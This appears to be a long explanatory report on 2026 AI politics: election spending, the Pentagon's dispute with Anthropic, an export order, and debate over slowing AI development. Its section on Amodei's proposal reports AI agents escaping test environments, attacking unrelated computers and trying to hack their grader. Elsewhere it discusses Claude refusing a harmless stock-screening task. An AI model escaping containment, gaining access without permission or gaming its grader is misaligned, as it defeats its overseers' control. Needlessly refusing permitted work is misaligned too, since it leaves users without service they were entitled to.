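| Public First | Its Democrats, including Scott Wiener, and Republican Senator Pete Ricketts in Nebraska | Most of its Republicans, including Moskowitz's opponent |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Every race in which they opposed a candidate | None |

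The last two groups, which attack the AI industry's political power, advertise a record of 11 wins in 11 contests. Both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the record counts his race twice and covers ten candidates. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night.

A very good year for Democrats is the simplest explanation for the results, which Public First called "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First made the same argument for safety rules on behalf of candidates in both parties, and the Democrats it backed won while the Republicans mostly lost. The three candidates Leading the Future backed who lost competitive races were also Republicans. If voters had been choosing mainly by AI policy, Public First's Republicans should have done better, unless voters did not know where those candidates stood.

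Others see a revolt against the industry itself. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in an NBC exit poll 56 percent said AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their vote. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In South Carolina, Annie Andrews made data centers part of her case against Darline Graham and won a Senate seat that Republicans had held for decades. The revolt may have contributed to the Democratic gains as well as benefited from them.

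But people often vote against a data center because of electricity bills, water or noise, so those votes are weak evidence of whether they want developers to publish plans for preventing a biological attack. A race whose result party could not explain would be a better test. In one such race, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, lost his seat despite the good year for his party. Many things could have decided that race, though, and Bores's defeat in another contest without a party divide suggests the opposite conclusion.

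A third explanation is that the money had become a liability. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Piper argued that AI companies could not copy the cryptocurrency industry's methods, which had seemed to work in 2024. The difference may be that most voters had no strong opinion about cryptocurrency in 2024, so a quiet campaign met little resistance, whereas many disliked the AI industry by 2026. But the safety side's money also came partly from an AI company, and nobody has shown that voters objected to it less.

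### Did the spending deter other legislators?

A super PAC can influence legislators without winning many races. State legislative campaigns are often cheap, so a legislator who saw $8 million of advertising against Bores might have decided that an AI bill was not worth the risk. White similarly argues that cryptocurrency super PACs get their leverage in Congress largely from lawmakers' fear of them. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI super PACs on both sides were also spending heavily on state elections.

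Legislators' public actions show little sign of fear. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois legislators passed their audit law almost unanimously after Leading the Future had begun attacking Bores, and Governor Pritzker signed it a month after Bores lost. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) likewise reported that the primary was no sign that future candidates would "cower" from supporting AI safety.

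This evidence is incomplete because nobody can count the bills that legislators privately decided not to write. Many of the 2026 bills were narrow, covering children or hiring, which could reflect caution about taking on frontier developers or what constituents wanted. Hochul proposed her rewrite about three weeks after Leading the Future named Bores as a target, but she was not a target herself, and industry groups had already been lobbying her for months.

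By the end of the campaign, legislators who voted against a safety bill could also expect opposition, from groups that had outspent the industry's. According to an article posted by Encode, Brad Carson, who leads Public First, called Bores's loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", and said pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Carson had donors to reassure, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for distancing itself. Leading the Future says that "2028 will show who actually cares" and that it is committed for several elections.

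## Pressure on Anthropic through its customers in 2026

Anthropic lost customers because of government orders in 2026, while AI companies and investors were spending heavily on that year's elections. In February the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's Claude models and told military contractors to stop all business with the company. In June a Commerce Department export order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. Investors also warned businesses against relying on Claude, and some customers cut back or left for their own reasons. The February action is the clearest example of customer pressure in these disputes, but it came from the government rather than the AI industry and concerned contract terms rather than a safety law.

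### Two limits on military use

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a person deciding each time. This history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin treated most of it as undisputed.

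Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which Anthropic, as its maker, was well placed to judge. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that Congress and the courts decide what surveillance is lawful. But a supplier may decline to sell for a particular use. The Pentagon was likewise free to switch to another developer, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so.

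On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with anyone affiliated with the department. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. This was a threat in Nozick's sense, because Hegseth controlled both penalties and meant them to change Anthropic's decision. The penalties were also inconsistent, since Claude was to be treated as a danger to national security under the first and as essential under the second. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

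### What the Pentagon told its contractors

The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth wrote on X that, effective immediately, no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

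Read literally, Hegseth's post meant that a shipbuilder could not use Claude for its payroll. It would also have stopped Amazon and Google, which both have military contracts, from selling Anthropic the computing power it runs on.

The formal letter that Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower, excluding the company from supplying products for national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Claude from the department's own systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with defense companies. On March 5, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label "plainly applies only to the use of Claude" as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

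Amodei's reading matched the letter, but Hegseth never withdrew his post, which announced a wider ban. In court, government lawyers conceded that no law authorized that ban but would not agree to an injunction against it. The ban therefore remained a problem for the shipbuilder's lawyers even if it was void. As Lin pointed out, the Pentagon chooses its contractors and could enforce the post by quietly giving the next contract to another company. She called the ban a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on a company through the firms that deal with it.

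Customers outside the military reacted too. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic to express what the company described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about associating with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. In early March, the journalist Booth reported that defense contractors were already dropping Anthropic's technology.

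### Two labels under two laws

The Pentagon applied the "supply chain risk" label under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the results conflict.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, as the appeals court read the law |
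| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | Blocked the label on March 26 | Declined to suspend the label on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Struck it down on August 27 | Upheld it 2–1 on September 25 |
| Position in November 2026 | Void unless a higher court restores it | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

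The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which includes the court's docket, dates the rehearing request to October 13. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

For contractors, the label still in force matters most. After the April ruling, MeriTalk, a publication about government technology, explained that contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. Lin's August decision did not change this. Days later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, announced that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

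### Was Claude a security risk?

The government's case began with a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the result. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic responded with evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and could not see what users typed. The government did not rebut this evidence. Its lawyers then argued instead that the company might corrupt a future version.

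The appeals court accepted a form of this second argument. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The 2018 law did not require a motive, so the judges could assume that Anthropic had "noble intentions" and still find a risk.

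This worry has some substance, because software that refuses a task at a critical moment could endanger a soldier, even if its maker meant well. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January.

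Both points had answers. In one known case of refusals, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation abroad. The government also conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The remaining question was whether the Pentagon trusted Anthropic, and a buyer that distrusts a supplier can usually just stop buying from it.

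The Pentagon's best argument for a formal label was that ending its own contracts would not keep Claude out of products it bought from other companies. The appeals court agreed that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without first examining every contractor's use of the model. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could probably have dealt with subcontractors, and she found no sign that officials had seriously considered any milder measure.

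Officials' conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. On March 4, two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that when government lawyers defended the label in May, other officials were working out how to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyberattacks. If, as Michael could argue, the right contract would have removed the risk, then the label served at least partly to obtain that contract.

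### Punishment for speech or for refusing a term

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied on Hegseth's attack on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and on Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. She noted that the limits on Claude had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had given the company a top secret clearance.

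The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting more regulation of AI, Bot Mutiny reported. The court seems right about regulation, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI laws for years without losing its military work, and the ban came a day after it refused the term. However, Lin's evidence mostly concerned the company's public account of the contract dispute, and Michael's memo makes it likely that this account played some part in the ban.

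Hegseth used language from the earlier fights over regulation. He accused Anthropic of hiding behind "effective altruism", which he also called "defective altruism". Four months earlier, David Sacks had accused the company of fearmongering to capture regulators. These remarks show that officials connected the company's limits with a movement they disliked, but they don't show that officials would have accepted the same limits from a company without that reputation.

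The case matters for any developer that limits how customers may use its models, whatever its view of legislation. In a dissent summarized by Bot Mutiny, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon can treat an openly stated limit as a security risk if the limit might deny the military a function, and can skip advance notice when it has a good reason to hurry. Developers can still set limits after the ruling, but doing so is riskier for those that sell to the Pentagon or its contractors.

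TechNet had opposed California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, but it joined three other trade groups in filing the *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, signed another brief for Anthropic, as did Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed their own. These groups disagreed with Anthropic about what the law should require of developers, but they shared its interest in being able to refuse a government contract without losing other customers.

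### The June order against Fable and Mythos

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order barring it from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The order could apply to them because American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

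The government had ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners, but the company disabled both models for everyone that evening. Anthropic said it had no choice. That is believable in the short run, because it would otherwise have had to establish the nationality of every user, including its business customers' staff, but excluding Americans was still the company's decision. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such checks in future.

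Anthropic said in a statement that the letter did not give details of the security concern. Willison (2026) copied the statement onto his blog in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, with the comment "Well this is nuts". Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, apologized to customers and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration among security and technology firms, some of which were hoping for wider access to Mythos to find and repair software flaws.

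In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Hegseth took the order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon "forever". His post does not show that the order was connected to the removal. The Commerce Department may have had a serious concern about these particular models, which were much more capable than the ones in the contract dispute. Without knowing the department's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was sensible, excessive or a continuation of the feud.

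Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed California's SB 1047, had warned that start-ups might "suddenly lose access" to a model under the bill. Customers did suddenly lose access to one, but the cause was a federal export order in June, and blocking state safety laws would not have protected them. SB 1047 would have required a court to act first, and the weaker laws that California and New York eventually passed give officials no power to withdraw a model. The firm's objection to sudden shutdowns was reasonable, and it applies more strongly to the June order, which took effect without a hearing or a public explanation.

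### Investors' warnings about relying on Claude

Chamath Palihapitiya, who runs the investment firm Social Capital and hosts a podcast with Sacks, criticized Claude for a different reason. On May 16 he gave the same stock-screening request to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and only Claude refused. Leodex's *Chamath Palihapitiya warns Anthropic's prompt screening poses enterprise risk* reports that he said businesses could send requests through software that switches between models, or use open models and set their own limits.

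One refusal is weak evidence of how often Claude refuses, because a model's answer can change with the wording or between attempts. The complaint is still fair in principle, since screening stocks is not dangerous and a business that has automated a task loses money when the model declines to do it. Refusals come partly from a developer's safety training, so a company that loses customers over them has a reason to train its models to refuse less. That pressure is healthy when it reduces mistaken refusals, but if customers equally dislike refusals that prevent serious harm, it could reduce those too.

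Palihapitiya also compared a company's reliance on one AI developer to keeping all its cash in one bank, according to Traders Union's *Betting on a single frontier lab increases risk, Chamath Palihapitiya warns*. That is ordinary advice about suppliers, and it applies equally to a business that depends on ChatGPT. The Pentagon gave the same reason in June for buying from several developers. The June order showed the risk in practice. Start-ups worried about a similar dependence later in the year, when AI leaders discussed slowing development.

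None of this was about Anthropic's support for regulation. Palihapitiya may also have disliked the company's politics, but his argument didn't depend on whether Anthropic had lobbied for a law.

### Why some customers cut back

Businesses that reduced their use of Claude in 2026 mostly had financial reasons. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Uber had used up its annual allowance for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, well ahead of schedule and then capped each developer's spending on individual tools at $1,500. Microsoft, which sells a competing programming assistant, withdrew its employees' access to Claude Code. Alex Karp, head of the data company Palantir, complained that OpenAI and Anthropic had mispriced their services and that customers got little value for their money.

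Others feared giving away too much information. Nolan (2026) reported that several executives and investors were warning about how much access AI developers were gaining to their customers, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told businesses they were paying for AI twice. Nadella had a commercial interest in saying so, because Microsoft competes with those developers for customers. But the warning was about all the leading developers, so it cannot have been a punishment for Anthropic's policies.

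In July 2026 one group of users cancelled, citing Anthropic's reported lobbying on open-weight models. These models compete with Claude, so restricting them could help Anthropic's business as well as public safety. Regulatory capture is therefore a more plausible suspicion here than it was for SB 53, which put most of its duties on Anthropic and its large rivals. How plausible depends on the rule, since limits on a few very dangerous models would help Anthropic much less than limits on open models in general.

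These users exercised an ordinary right to stop paying a company whose politics they disliked. Unlike Hegseth, they did not threaten other buyers' businesses to stop them from buying Claude. But a public cancellation is weak evidence of motive, because the user may also have been unhappy with the price, the usage limits or the refusals. It also doesn't show how many others left quietly or stayed.

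### Did Anthropic lose business?

Anthropic lost government work, and by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. The direct loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, roughly 0.5% of the nearly $20 billion in annual revenue that sources described to Booth in early March.

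Losing contractors would cost Anthropic more. It told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company made this forecast while seeking an injunction, and assumed that both the wider boycott and the ban across federal agencies would stand. Lin blocked both within a month.

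Total revenue kept rising quickly. Each estimate below is revenue from a recent period projected over a whole year. The estimates come from Booth, Liyanage's *Can Claude Stay in the AI Race?* (2026), Particle News and Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*.

| Time | Annualized revenue | Stage of the disputes |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Contract talks under way |
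| February 2026 | About $14 billion | Talks breaking down |
| Early March | Nearly $20 billion | Days after the ban |
| April | $30 billion | First court rulings |
| Late May or June | $47 billion | After Palihapitiya's criticism |
| July | More than $65 billion | After the June order |

The figures are unaudited, and Weiss Ratings cautions that Anthropic appears to count the full value of some sales through cloud companies, while its peers count only their own share. If Anthropic used this method throughout, every figure in the table would be too high compared with rivals' figures, but the method would not produce a fourfold rise between February and July. Investors do not seem to have been deterred either, as they valued the company at about $380 billion in its funding round early in the year and about $965 billion in the next one.

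Growth on this scale could still hide losses, because nobody knows how much Anthropic would have earned without the disputes. The government told Lin that the higher valuation showed the company was unharmed, and she replied that her injunction had protected it. A shortage of computing power may also have limited any losses. According to Particle News, demand was straining the company's supply, so when a defense contractor left, Anthropic could sell the same capacity to another customer.

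Some consumers sided with Anthropic. Booth reported that on February 28, the day after Trump's and Hegseth's posts, Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's American store. This probably brought in little money at first, since the ranking covers free downloads and much of Anthropic's growth came from companies buying Claude Code. The publicity may also have helped Anthropic win business customers. Liyanage cites data from Ramp, a corporate card company, showing that Anthropic won about 70 percent of deals in which it competed directly with OpenAI. But Claude's strength at programming explains that at least as well, and the early March revenue estimate came too soon after the ban to reflect much of a political effect.

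The July figure is also too early to show what the open-weight cancellations cost. The evidence on the Pentagon dispute suggests that Anthropic lost a valuable group of customers but grew by more than it lost. It could absorb the loss because businesses wanted more of its product than it could supply. A developer that earned half its income from defense contractors would have found it much harder to refuse Hegseth.

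## The dispute over slowing AI development in late 2026

In September 2026, three months after the export order that took Fable and Mythos offline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably. Amodei now fit Cambridge Dictionary's definition of a "decel". His opponents called people like him doomers, but they relied more on the charge that AI companies wanted the government to protect them from competition.

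### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

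Researchers had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety before, but Coxon drew much more attention, partly because of the timing. That summer the two companies had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems without permission. Both had paused some tests while they added safeguards.

The other difference was that important people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

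Hubinger's reply is probably better evidence than the resignation. Coxon could say from experience that the companies were racing, but working on AI models doesn't show whether the models will kill people by 2030. Hubinger was describing the state of his own field at his own company, and he had strong professional reasons to describe it more favorably.

The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI had gained more importance with the public in one week than in the previous year. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce his bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

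### What Amodei proposed

Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, four days after Coxon's posts. He wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026).

The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei feared it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, and thought companies should pursue it very carefully "if at all".

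His second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack into the program that was grading its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is his own judgment, and a reader can doubt it and still find the incident alarming. He didn't treat the problem as OpenAI's alone, since Anthropic and others had had similar but less severe incidents.

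His plan had three steps, which companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order.

| Step | What would happen | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get lasting, employee-like access to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess models and how developers train them | Each developer; Anthropic committed itself at once |
| Democratic coordination | Developers agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress" | Developers in democratic countries, with government support |
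| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate as far as they can verify that each side is complying | The United States, its allies and countries such as China |

Amodei wrote that developers should take enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm it, but that this pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the well-known 2023 proposal to pause AI had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thought an extra year or two of work with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

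This answers the old question of what anyone would do with more time, but it also gives accelerationists an argument. If researchers learn about dangerous models mainly by studying capable ones, slowing down too early wastes time. Amodei admits that people he disagreed with in 2023 wanted to slow down too early. He has to show that 2026 is the right moment, and the summer's incidents are his best evidence.

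The three steps also reflect different positions that the "decel" label lumps together. Embedded evaluation, the first step, is a demanding form of transparency, while the second would slow development itself. Anthropic promised to take only the first step unilaterally. That was consistent with Amodei's argument, because a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. But it meant the company could call for a slowdown in September without yet having to slow down.

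### Evaluators without a regulator

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who wanted more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, and called the industry's present state a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. But he objected to letting the companies police themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei deplored and was preparing to go public while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale.

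The share sale makes the second step harder for Anthropic to carry out, whatever Amodei believes. Investors who buy the shares will be paying for years of rapid growth, and they are likely to resist a slowdown that reduces it. A public company can still act responsibly, however, and Anthropic needs money to stay at the frontier.

Karpf also objected to the comparison with banking. Amodei had cited bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf replied that bank regulators influence banks only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's example of an evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and has no such powers. If its staff found that Anthropic was cutting corners, they could report it, but Anthropic could ignore them or end the arrangement, with some damage to its reputation.

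Amodei had partly anticipated this by asking governments to require other frontier developers to match Anthropic's commitment. A legal requirement would make it harder to remove an inconvenient evaluator. Voluntary access is useful in the meantime because legislators can't sensibly write rules about training methods they have never seen.

METR also drew criticism from the right. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety experts with people who had worked against online disinformation, whom the foundation regards as censors. The paper objected that METR was Anthropic's favored evaluator, that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders, and that METR worked with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Only the first point bears directly on METR's reliability, because an evaluator that depends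 on the goodwill of the company it evaluates may be too lenient. A law could reduce that danger by having someone else choose or pay the evaluator.

Foundation for Freedom Online feared that evaluators would become unelected overseers of the industry. Karpf had the opposite fear, that they would have no power over it. They can't both be right about the same scheme, but the foundation's fear could come true if a law let evaluators block a model without defining when they could do so.

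### Liability instead of approval

David Sacks wanted developers to be liable for harm and did not want officials to approve models in advance. There is a good argument for this. A court considers harm that has already happened, with evidence from both sides, while an official who approves models has to guess what they will do. Officials also get blamed for disasters but seldom for delays, which gives them a reason to be too cautious. The industry could also capture an approval office.

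Liability works best when the harm is limited and can be traced to a developer that is able to pay. A developer probably couldn't pay for the damage from the botnet Amodei describes. If the damage were $300 billion, it would exceed four years of Anthropic's revenue at its July rate, and it would bankrupt a smaller developer. Because a company can't lose more than it owns, it has too little reason to prevent losses larger than that. Governments often deal with this by requiring insurance or setting safety rules in advance, as they do for nuclear power.

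People who say that existing liability law is enough are defending a weaker system than the one in SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed. That bill relied heavily on liability by the time the legislature passed it, and Andreessen Horowitz had objected that it created new liability. Ordinary negligence law may hold a careless developer liable, but nobody will know until a court decides a serious case.

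### Alarm as a sales pitch

Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed the alarm as a sales pitch. A company that warns that its product may soon be powerful enough to take over the internet is also telling investors that the product is extraordinary, and Anthropic was about to raise money from them. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's advocacy had brought accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

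The explanation fits some of the people involved better than others. Coxon gave up a good deal by leaving Anthropic two months before his shares were due to vest, and Hubinger's statement that the company had no plan is hardly good advertising. The suspicion is more reasonable for Amodei, but a warning that helps a company can still be true, as when a locksmith warns about burglars. Huang also had an interest, because developers would need fewer Nvidia chips if they trained fewer or smaller models.

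### A stronger case for capture

The accusation of regulatory capture fits Amodei's second step better than it fitted California's SB 53. Hashim (2026) reported in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that Sacks strongly opposed the companies' calls for the government to coordinate a slowdown and warned of "regulatory capture". In the United States, competitors that agree to limit what they produce usually break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. To an investor in a smaller company, asking for that support looks like asking for permission to form a cartel.

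Amodei himself supplied some of the evidence that coordination would favor established companies. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant that no company would have to fall behind by being careful, which is the purpose of coordination. But a rule that preserves every leading company's advantage also protects those companies from new competitors.

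How much a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on the rule. Suppose a small developer is six months behind the leader. If a law makes everyone improve at half speed, the small developer needs a year to reach the leader's current level, and by then the leader is still ahead. If the law halves the speed of only the most capable models, the small developer catches up in about a year. Critics who call every slowdown regulatory capture ignore this second kind of rule, though Amodei's three steps did not commit him to it. Letting followers catch up would also mean that more companies had models near the danger point.

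Start-ups that built products on other companies' models also worried about a slowdown, because it would delay the next model. Pacing would leave existing models on sale, so these start-ups did not face the sudden loss that Anthropic's customers had suffered in June. But a start-up may be selling a product that works four times out of five, on the assumption that a better model will soon make it reliable. If it has money for 18 months and the model takes 24, it fails. Changing suppliers would not help, because in a coordinated slowdown all the leading suppliers slow down together.

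That is a real claim of harm to customers, and it doesn't depend on misreading a proposal. But a slowdown would also help some start-ups, since a new model can suddenly make a small company's product unnecessary. And customers who connect AI agents to their own computers have as much reason as anyone to want agents that don't attack things.

### Was the resignation "orchestrated"?

Critics soon began targeting Coxon rather than his argument. On September 16, Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

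Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long tried to build human-level AI, made a more careful version of the charge in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He accepted that Coxon's fears seemed sincere and that his technical credentials were real, but disputed the popular story of a programmer who suddenly became alarmed while doing his job. In Goertzel's account, Coxon had belonged to an organized network of people worried about AI before he joined either company, and then chose when to speak out with the network's help.

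If Goertzel is right, outsiders can learn less from the resignation than many assumed, because Coxon may have reached his conclusion before he saw a company from the inside. He would still have witnessed how the companies behaved, and the network can't explain why the head of alignment science at Anthropic agreed with him.

On September 24, Pirate Wires, which had mocked Helen Toner as a decel in 2023, reported that the public relations firm DEY. had been booking Coxon's interviews, although Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any third parties. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, a copy of the report that SmokingJoe (2026) posted to the Free Republic forum, says the firm represents many prominent advocates of AI safety. One source also told Pirate Wires that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, another well-known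 safety advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

All of this rests on unnamed sources, and the two claims differ in importance. A person who suddenly has a hundred million readers and many calls from journalists might well hire someone to answer them, and that would not show that anybody had planned the resignation. The claim about Soares, if true, would show some planning, but it comes from a single source. If the firm was arranging Coxon's interviews when he denied working with anyone, the denial was false, and viewers were entitled to know who was helping him. That would not make his account of the companies less accurate.

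The accusations also contradict one another. In one, activists opposed to the AI companies placed a man inside them. In another, which also circulated widely that month, the alarm was a scheme to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. A publicity campaign can have unlikely supporters, but it would be strange for Anthropic to promote itself through an employee who accused it of gambling with people's lives.

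### Model Republic's count of the backlash

The people who had alleged hidden coordination soon faced the same accusation. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) examined these critics in Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project. Tyler Johnston was investigating his own opponents, because he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before.

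Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and to identify dozens of accounts that had helped spread the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and counted how often each appeared per day. The nine included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law could substitute for regulation. The arguments were not new, but all nine became much more frequent right after Coxon resigned.

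Johnston found that the posts came largely from an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. They included Andreessen Horowitz, the super PAC Leading the Future, the All-In podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and the advocacy groups Alliance for the Future and Innovation Council Action. The White House had shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston also named active critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who thought the fears about AI were industry hype. He acknowledged that many well-funded groups were promoting warnings about AI, and concluded that the accusation of running a messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

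The analysis gives good evidence that people with a stake in avoiding regulation did much to spread the criticism, but much weaker evidence that they coordinated it. Johnston chose accounts because they were promoting the criticism, so his sample can't show what share of all critics had industry ties. The sudden rise could also have happened without coordination, because few people had any reason to post about METR until Amodei named it as a possible evaluator. Applying the same method to those who praised Coxon would very likely reveal another overlapping set of accounts with shared donors and friends.

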